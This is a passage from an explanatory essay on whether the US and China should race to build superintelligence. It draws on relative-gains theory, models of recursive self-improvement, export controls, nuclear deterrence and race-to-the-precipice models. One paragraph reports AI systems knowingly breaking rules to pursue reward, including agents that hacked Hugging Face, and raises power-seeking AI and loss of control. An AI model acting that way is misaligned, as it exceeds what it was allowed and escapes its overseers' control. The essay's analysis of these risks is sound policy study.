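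But a country that uses part of its lead for safety has less of it left. In the example, the careful leader ends up 3 months ahead, much less than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner compared to the Gulf War. He thought a few months might be enough if progress became very fast. The more a government believes that every month of lead brings power, the less willing it will be to give up months for safety.

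### A coalition that leads and then shares

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a way to combine a lead in AI with international cooperation in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they preferred to stop competing and accept a share of the benefits. Amodei compared the offer to "Atoms for Peace", the 1950s American programme that gave other countries access to civilian nuclear technology.

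Amodei's plan treats AI as a contest for the lead, but one whose outcome would benefit nearly everyone. The coalition would make competing less attractive to its adversaries and accepting its terms more attractive. This works only if adversaries believe that the coalition will share the benefits as promised after it has won, when nobody will be strong enough to make it do so. A government that expects the coalition to demand regime change has reason to race harder. In 2026, Amodei was calling for the industry to pace its development.

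### Relative gains

Long before AI, international relations theorists debated why a state might refuse a deal that would make it better off. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that because no world government protects states from one another, an insecure state that could gain by cooperating has to ask "Who will gain more?" A partner that gets two thirds of the benefit might use the extra strength to attack it. Realists such as Waltz, who explain world politics mainly by the struggle for power and security, distinguish a state's relative gains, measured against its rival, from its absolute gains, measured against its own earlier position.

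Joseph Grieco turned this idea into a formula in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He described states as "defensive positionalists", meaning that they try above all to stop others from gaining on them. If *V* is a state's own gain and *W* is its rival's gain, the state's utility is

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *k* measures how much the state minds a gap. In Grieco's view, *k* is always above zero, even between allies, and is higher between enemies. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to us and 14 to our rival. With *k* = 3, the deal scores 10 − 3 × 4, or −2, and we refuse it even though it would leave us 10 better off. With *k* = 1, the same deal scores 6 and we accept. In general, a state accepts a deal that benefits it if the rival's gain is less than 1 + 1/*k* times its own.

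The formula also applies to the earlier game in which two countries race or hold back, and each loses 50 in an accident if both race. The table shows our utility for several values of *k*.

| Outcome | Our gain | Rival's gain | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deal above | 10 | 14 | 10 | 6 | −2 | −10 |
| We race alone | 5 | −5 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 55 |
| We hold back alone | −5 | 5 | −5 | −15 | −35 | −55 |
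| Both race and the accident follows | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 |

The accident scores −50 in every column because both sides lose equally, which leaves no gap for *k* to multiply, and the state's own loss counts in full. A state that cared only about the gap would be indifferent between this accident and mutual restraint, since neither leaves it behind its rival. Grieco's states also care about their own losses, so even a government that strongly minds a rival's gains has a reason to avoid a catastrophe that would strike both.

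A high *k* can still outweigh that reason. When *k* is 3, holding back alone scores −35, which is better than the accident, but when *k* is above 4.5 it scores worse. The state would then rather risk ruin for everyone than let its rival win. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear this reasoning. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

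Waltz's own explanation suggests a limit to how large *k* should be. If a state minds falling behind because a rival might use its lead to conquer or destroy it, falling behind cannot be worse than being conquered or destroyed. A government that cares only about survival should therefore never prefer extinction to falling behind, though one that values its political system above survival might.

In *Neo-institutional realism*, Robert Lieshout (1992) found two problems with Grieco's account. First, Grieco wrote that a state will refuse to cooperate if its partner gains more, but his formula allows exceptions. If *k* is 0.7, a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other scores 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 for the first state, so it accepts even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Second, Grieco didn't compare the deal with what would happen without it. A state may dislike an ally's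 larger gain and still join the alliance if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it.

Without a deal on AI, countries may end up in a dangerous race. Suppose an agreement to limit AI is the deal worth 10 to us and 14 to our rival, and *k* is 3. Suppose also that if we refuse it, both countries race, with some chance of the accident and no change otherwise. We should then accept the deal, which scores −2, if the accident is more than 4 per cent likely, since a 4 per cent chance of losing 50 also scores −2. A shared danger can therefore make an unequal agreement acceptable even if both governments care as much as before about their rival's gains.

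### When relative gains block cooperation

Grieco treated concern for relative gains as part of what states want, though he allowed its strength to vary. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced it instead to states' circumstances. The states in his model care only about their absolute gains. If war would do little enough damage to be a real option, a state that gains more today can use its advantage to attack tomorrow, so its partner's relative loss becomes an absolute loss later. Cooperation then breaks down. If war would be too damaging to be worth fighting, the same gap does no harm and the states can cooperate.

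In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), the political scientist Steven Miller reads Powell as showing that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause, because the dangers a state faces explain how much it minds its rival's gains. In terms of Grieco's formula, Powell's model explains why *k* is high in some situations and low in others.

For AI, *k* should depend on whether a country could turn a lead into conquest. Nuclear weapons keep it low as long as each side can retaliate after any attack. *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995) notes that even John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, conceded that relative gains may matter less when such defensive technologies prevail. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines or stop all its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures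 could defeat these methods. If he is right, the United States and China have less reason to fear each other's gains from AI than many advocates of racing suppose.

Miller warns that if one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can eliminate the other, there may be no future rounds to make cooperation worthwhile. A superintelligence powerful enough to disarm a rival would remove the main reason for conditional cooperation when the stakes were highest.

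*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more. An example suggests why. Suppose the deal worth 10 to us and 14 to our rival leaves a third country with nothing. We fall 4 behind our rival but move 10 ahead of the third country, an average lead of 3. If we care about the average gap and *k* = 3, the deal scores 10 + 9, or 19, instead of the −2 it scores with only one rival. Refusing also becomes riskier, because our rival can make the deal with the third country instead.

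Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the states are not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, though how much less depends on the payoffs. In Skyrms's stag hunt, sharing the deer scores 4 under Grieco's formula whatever *k* is, because both hunters gain equally. Leaving for a hare scores 3 + 3*k*, because the other hunter gets nothing. When *k* is above one third, leaving scores higher than sharing, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals who would both prefer restraint based on their own gains alone can therefore lose the motive for it if they care even moderately about each other's gains.

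Grieco challenged these results in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with Powell and Snidal. He objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that avoided the realist argument, and that Powell had overlooked other reasons for states to worry about gaps. Snidal replied with another proof that the effect weakens as the number of states grows, this time without the assumptions Grieco disputed.

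By these conditions, AI is a difficult case for cooperation, because two countries lead the field and the technology may favour attack over defence. But the absolute gains could be very large, and Keohane and Martin, citing Snidal, expect relative gains to matter less when that is so. They also think international institutions can help by showing each state what the others are gaining, for instance by disclosing military spending. An agreement on AI might need to offer similar reassurance, since a government that cannot see its rival's gains may assume they are large.

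### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI or superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: losing to a rival, provoking a war, and losing control of AI. The danger of losing is a poor reason on its own to stay out of a race, since a country that holds back is easier to overtake. But they doubt that China is racing yet, and if it isn't, an American sprint could prompt it to start and so create the danger of losing to it.

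A war could start in several ways. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let machines decide when to launch, as the Soviet "dead hand" system gives some precedent for doing. Because governments cannot count AI capabilities as they can missiles and aircraft, two countries could each believe that they would win. A state might also attack before its rival gained a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would do this, since many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state would be extremely dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

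In *Racing Toward Clarity* (2025), an essay in a RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable. One reason is that states often fight because they misjudge each other's strength or intentions, and Rendall and colleagues cite her among writers who suggest that AGI might be less prone than people to such errors. If the most dangerous period is when nobody knows who is ahead, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about state risk would also favour passing through it faster.

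Kreps's argument works only if faster development actually ends the uncertainty. A finished AGI could still be hard to compare with a rival's, and its owner would have reasons to hide what it could do. Clarity might also be dangerous. If one country were obviously about to gain a decisive lead, the other would know how little time it had left to act. The argument is therefore more persuasive if the two countries are roughly equal, or if nuclear deterrence survives whatever AI can do.

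The danger of losing control of the technology sets the AI race apart from earlier arms races. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such AI might fail to gain power, and Rendall and colleagues do not claim that catastrophe is certain, but they argue that a race makes it more likely by leaving less time for safety research, encouraging secrecy, and making it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together.

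Rendall and colleagues also question whether a lead would bring the caution that Aschenbrenner expected. His plan assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and could then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules without unacceptable sacrifices. It also assumes that American leaders would want to use their lead to improve safety, but Rendall and colleagues see little concern in the Trump administration about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intend. A longer lead will not make the technology safer unless the administration changes its priorities, though a supporter of racing could reply that this is a reason to change them and keep the lead.

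Rendall and colleagues put more faith in safety research that countries share, or that one country carries out and gives away, than in a treaty. They doubt that limits on AI would last, because better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have harmed Americans too. Similarly, a country that wants to win the AI race still benefits if its rival can keep its own AI under control. Governments can share safety methods without trusting each other, provided the methods do not also make the rival's AI much more powerful.

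### What does the winner do next?

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen asks supporters of a race to explain what they would do after winning it. In his scenario, the United States builds AGI a year or two before China. China's leaders see that it is possible, declare a national emergency and start catching up, copying or stealing what they can. The United States could sabotage Chinese computers, bomb Chinese data centres, share the technology, or simply enjoy a year of rapid growth. Branwen doubts that a government would choose the more drastic options, and the milder ones would leave it with a rival that also has AGI. He argues that asking the AGI for a better idea would not help if the government would reject every plan the AGI could carry out.

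He compares this to the end of the Manhattan Project. American scientists had set out to build the bomb before Germany did, and that reason disappeared once it was clear that Germany had no serious project. They built the bomb anyway, and other countries then wanted their own. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up, which might have preserved the American monopoly, but the government was never going to do it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

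Aschenbrenner and Amodei both have answers to Branwen's question. Aschenbrenner would use the lead to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength, and Amodei would use it to draw other countries into the democratic coalition. Both plans require the leader to stay far enough ahead for long enough that its rival stops trying to catch up, and on Branwen's assumptions the leader would have two years at most.

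## Would the winner of an AI race gain a lasting advantage?

If a lead in AI would let the leader dominate everyone else permanently, the contest is close to zero-sum, because the loser would lose almost everything. If a lead would only bring better products and somewhat better weapons for a few months, the two countries are ordinary competitors, and neither has much reason to take large risks to win.

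In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom says a country has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is large enough for "complete world domination". In an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that a country can be much stronger than its opponents without having such an advantage. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but it didn't get the lasting political outcome it wanted in any of those wars. It fought them with limited means, however, so they don't show what it could have done without those limits. Advocates of racing therefore have to show that AI could give the United States a greater advantage than it had in those wars, and could do so soon enough to justify racing.

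### How a small lead could grow

The argument for a decisive advantage is that AI systems will do more and more of AI research, so better AI will bring faster progress. The leader would then pull further ahead even if its rivals worked just as hard. Before they could catch up or attack, it would use its AI to build weapons or an economy that they could not match.

Whether the gap widens depends on how much AI progress speeds up further progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study this through algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when training a system of a given ability takes less computing power. Their key number is an elasticity, the percentage by which the improvement made each month would rise if efficiency were 1 per cent higher. If it is more than 1, efficiency growth speeds up even without extra researchers or chips,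 which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if it is less than 1, growth slows unless companies keep adding researchers and chips.

Suppose a follower always reaches each level of efficiency four months after the leader, and the leader is now 1.5 times as efficient as the follower. The table shows how that ratio would change.

| Elasticity | Now | In 4 months | In 6 months | In 7 months |
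|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The follower is four months behind the leader in every case, but with an elasticity of 2, the gap in efficiency keeps growing. The leader's efficiency would become infinite after eight months, which is impossible, so some shortage would have to slow the process before then. The size of the leader's advantage would depend on when that happened.

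### How much AI speeds up AI research

To judge whether AI research has reached the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Past models trained with 2.7 times as much computing power have scored about 6.5 points higher, and they assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 would add the same number of points. They estimate that efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, and that both have roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself if 6.5 more points multiply research effort by about 2.7, or about 15 per cent for each point.

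The evidence from 2025 and 2026 falls short of a 15 per cent productivity gain per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, its report on that model's abilities and risks, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

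Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers and found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point. But the return seems to be rising, and the return on the latest few points can be much higher than the average over all 16. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. The models it had released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time.

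Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Faster coding also does not speed up every part of research. In 2024 OpenAI used roughly 90 per cent of its research and development computing power on experiments and other work outside final training runs. An AI that thinks of ten times as many ideas still has to wait for computers to test them. Good training data may also run short. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could improve rapidly at narrow tasks with clear answers, such as making software run faster, but more slowly at the broad abilities that an economy or an army needs. According to figures for mid-2026, the leading companies still needed more chips and researchers to keep up their pace.

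### How far behind are the followers?

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this lag is also a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 the previous November.

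Other measurements show the followers further behind. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. One possible reason for the difference is that developers can train their models to do well on questions they have seen. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly on which open models trailed by about seven months.

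Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, revived the argument in July 2026. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose and published, but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks that made closed models profitable, which they think was never true of DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model from early 2025.

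All these lags are shorter than the one-to-three-year lead that Aschenbrenner compared to the Gulf War. But they cover only released models, and a company may be using a much stronger system internally. If AI research accelerates, the relevant comparison is between the strongest internal systems.

American policy aims to lengthen the lag. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that they have cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars and provoked Chinese restrictions on critical minerals, while firms such as DeepSeek went on to build advanced models anyway. Epoch's estimates give him some support. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and it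 scored only 2 points lower less than six months later. (Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.)

This suggests that a shortage of chips does little to stop a company from following the frontier cheaply. It may do more to stop a company from overtaking the leader or serving many customers at once. Triolo quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic as saying that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. The lag alone cannot settle the dispute, because nobody knows how close Chinese companies would have come without the controls. The controls have also kept changing. In April 2025 the US government banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier rules. It reversed the ban within months, and in December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200.

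### Imitation, theft and sabotage

Followers can also shorten the lag without repeating the leader's research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a company can "distil" a rival's model by training its own on that model's answers. A government could also steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Only the top level of a common five-level cybersecurity scale protects against a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level 2 or 3 and doubt that quick fixes could get them much higher.

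Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by the computing power they have to adapt and run AI systems. A state that steals the leader's model can therefore match its quality but still be unable to run as many copies. If the leader has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many copies of the same model.

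How much theft helps the follower also depends on the speed of progress. In the bottom row of the table above, suppose theft cuts the follower's lag from four months to one. After seven months, the leader's efficiency is twice the follower's instead of five times. Theft has removed most of the gap, but a one-month lag now means a larger difference in efficiency than a four-month lag did at the start. AI might also help companies defend their networks, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that nobody yet knows whether it will favour attackers or defenders.

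A rival that could not keep up might try to stop the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or bomb the projects, an arrangement they call mutually assured AI malfunction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that the threat is credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and neither would have reliable intelligence about when to strike. Covert sabotage is more plausible but might delay a project by only a few months.

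Katzke and Futerman warn about losing control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the rapid acceleration that would create a huge lead would also make losing control more likely. If that happened, no country would hold the advantage.

### From better AI to greater power

The winner of an AI race would have to turn even a large lead into economic or military strength before it could dominate anyone. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied how earlier industrial revolutions changed the balance between leading states. He found that the countries that gained most were those that spread general-purpose technologies throughout their economies. Inventing the technologies first or dominating the newest industry mattered less. Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United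 States became the leading economy. Ding's explanation is that the United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and used machine tools across many industries. In the 1980s, many observers expected Japan to overtake the United States because it excelled at consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses made wider use of computers.

If AI follows this pattern, having the best model a few months early matters less than how quickly factories, hospitals and armies learn to use AI. So far they have been slow to learn. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

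Ding's cases all involve technologies that people had to learn to use, and he explains his finding by the scarcity of skilled people. AI that could do an engineer's job might remove that scarcity and so spread faster. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that superintelligence would transform science and industry so quickly that its first owner's economy would leave all others behind. Ding's finding is therefore a good guide to the effects of AI that assists workers, but it is less reliable for AI that replaces them.

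A lead in AI may also be slow to produce a military advantage. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary of a 2023 paper by Ding and Allan Dafoe, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and AI is unlikely to provide those quickly. A superintelligence could soon design a better drone, but a country would still have to build many of them, and robots have improved more slowly than software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether any single improvement in AI would be decisive. If abilities rise through 30 levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

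### Would nuclear deterrents survive?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a decisive advantage for either would have to overcome the other's weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit nuclear weapons with preventing total war between the superpowers in the twentieth century, because either side could expect that if it attacked, the other would destroy it in a second strike. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to change this, because the weaker side can deter the stronger one as long as it can destroy some of its cities, even if it can't match its drones or computers.

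Fearon considers several ways AI might take that ability away. It might hack the systems that command an enemy's missiles, but the enemy could disconnect those systems from outside networks. It might make missile defence perfect, which Fearon doubts is physically possible. Even then, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he suspects there would then be bigger problems than nuclear weapons. He also objects to assuming that AI could do anything physics allows, since no policy could protect anyone from such an AI, and nobody could safely trust their own government with it.

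Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be likely even if it is hard to imagine. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Although the comparison shows why confidence is unwarranted, it does not establish that disarmament is possible, and a government cannot plan around an ability nobody can describe.

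Fearon's argument is strongest when the lead is small or grows slowly, because his countermeasures take time to prepare. The outcome he describes is also less safe than it may seem. If governments hid bombs in each other's cities, they might deter invasion, but an accident or a theft could kill millions. Fearon himself expects that a threat to existing nuclear forces would set off a costly and dangerous effort to restore them. Deterrence protects vital interests, such as territory, but it would not stop a leader in AI from winning markets and allies.

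### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The atomic bomb is one example of a revolutionary weapon that a single country had to itself. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Nobody doubted that they worked, because the United States had used two to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The atomic monopoly gave the United States some security. The country cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years, although the Soviet army in Europe remained much larger than the Western forces facing it. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning. The public did not know that these planes were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The promise of American protection also helped bring Western European countries into NATO in 1949.

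But its nuclear monopoly didn't let the United States dictate terms. The Soviet Union kept control of Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blockaded Berlin. It also rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. In China, communists won the civil war in 1949.

One reason was that the United States had few bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it had 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled. In May 1949 an American military committee estimated that dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The United States had lost its monopoly by the time it had thousands of bombs.

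The American government also misjudged how long its lead would last. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953. Klaus Fuchs, a former Los Alamos physicist, had given Soviet intelligence details of the Nagasaki bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. The rivalry then became more dangerous for the United States. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war was between one in three and even.

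The case supports Ding and Dafoe's point about numbers and shows how espionage can shorten a lead. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because a bomb cannot help design or build the next one. A four-year lead in a technology that improved itself could be worth far more. The monopoly might also have lasted if a different government had launched the early attack that von Neumann favoured.

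### Telling a decisive prize from an ordinary advantage

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that if China lost a decisive contest, either the Communist Party would fall from power or the country would cease to be a great power. An ordinary advantage leaves the loser able to refuse the winner's demands. Mateusz gives two examples of this lesser advantage: a leader that could win a war but only with heavy losses, and one that bargains from a stronger position but still has to compromise. The United States in 1948 fits the second description.

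Whether the winner's advantage would last affects whether racing makes sense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first give a country 4 points for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint, then lower the 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage looks doubtful. Given their other numbers, racing still never scores lower than holding back, whatever the rival does. Their case against racing therefore also depends on their claim that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race.

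A decisive prize would look more likely if the leader's progress sped up while its chips and staff stayed the same, because the feedback loop would then be sustaining itself. The gap in ability between leader and follower should also widen, even if the follower stayed the same number of months behind. The change in Epoch's estimates from 7 points to 8 is too small to show this, since the error range for Kimi K2.6 alone is 148 to 159. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour, and to run randomised trials of how much each improvement in AI speeds up research. Those figures could reveal an acceleration before the gap in test scores did.

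To gain a lasting advantage, the leader would have to turn faster research into economic or military power. Signs of this would include output growing much faster in the leading country than in one a few months behind, or the leader's forces receiving large numbers of new weapons within months of their design. If nine in ten executives were still reporting no effect from AI, Ding's slower pattern would be the better guide.

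Outsiders are unlikely to see the most important evidence, which is whether the leader could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. A government that had learned to track submarines would keep this secret so that its rival did not respond. Outsiders might notice the rival building more missiles or putting its forces on higher alert, but it would do the same if it wrongly believed its deterrent was in danger.

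## When does a shared danger give rivals a reason to hold back?

Even a country that expects the winner of an AI race to gain a lasting advantage may do better by holding back, if racing makes a catastrophe likely enough. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have used formal models to work out how likely and how bad the catastrophe would have to be. They have reached opposite conclusions about whether it helps rivals to know each other's progress.

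### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that many later ones start from. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

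Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent.

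The next table applies their formulas to other cases, again with μ = 2. It shows the risk of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity and extra teams both raise the risk here, but extra teams do not always do so. If capability matters more (μ = 4), enmity (*e*) is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is slightly lower with five teams (4.0 per cent) than with two (4.7 per cent). This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

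Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the teams would be safest if none of them knew how capable any team was. In their model, when everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, so a team with a very narrow lead takes almost no precautions.

More recent work finds the same pressure among companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether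 or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls these conditions the "suicide region" and finds that they arise when everyone shares the danger but the winner takes nearly all of the prize.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. They find that when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can also make the race safer, because each can then invest in both speed and safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the link between competition and neglect of safety by developers is by now a familiar result. The size of the effect is much less certain.

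Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, so in their model a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a hated rival. This leaves out a case that matters a great deal for governments, in which a disaster is several times worse than losing and the best choice might be to stop racing altogether.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, even if governments do not care about humanity. They assume that a state cares above all about its own survival and regards falling under a rival's power as no better than extinction. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It treats these outcomes as equally bad, so building is the safer choice. But if an agreement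 reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, holding back would be safer.

In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. The equivalent threshold in Skyrms's stag hunt is 75 per cent. They conclude that countries could keep an agreement even if their ways of checking compliance were far from perfect.

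The numbers illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it. If a supporter of racing put a lone victory at 12 instead of 2, the table would become a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers in their own tables is reliable, but here people disagree about the order itself.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to derive the order from four variables:

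- the capability gap between the leading country and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (losing a safe race costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, measured against a safe win worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes it harder to predict who will win.

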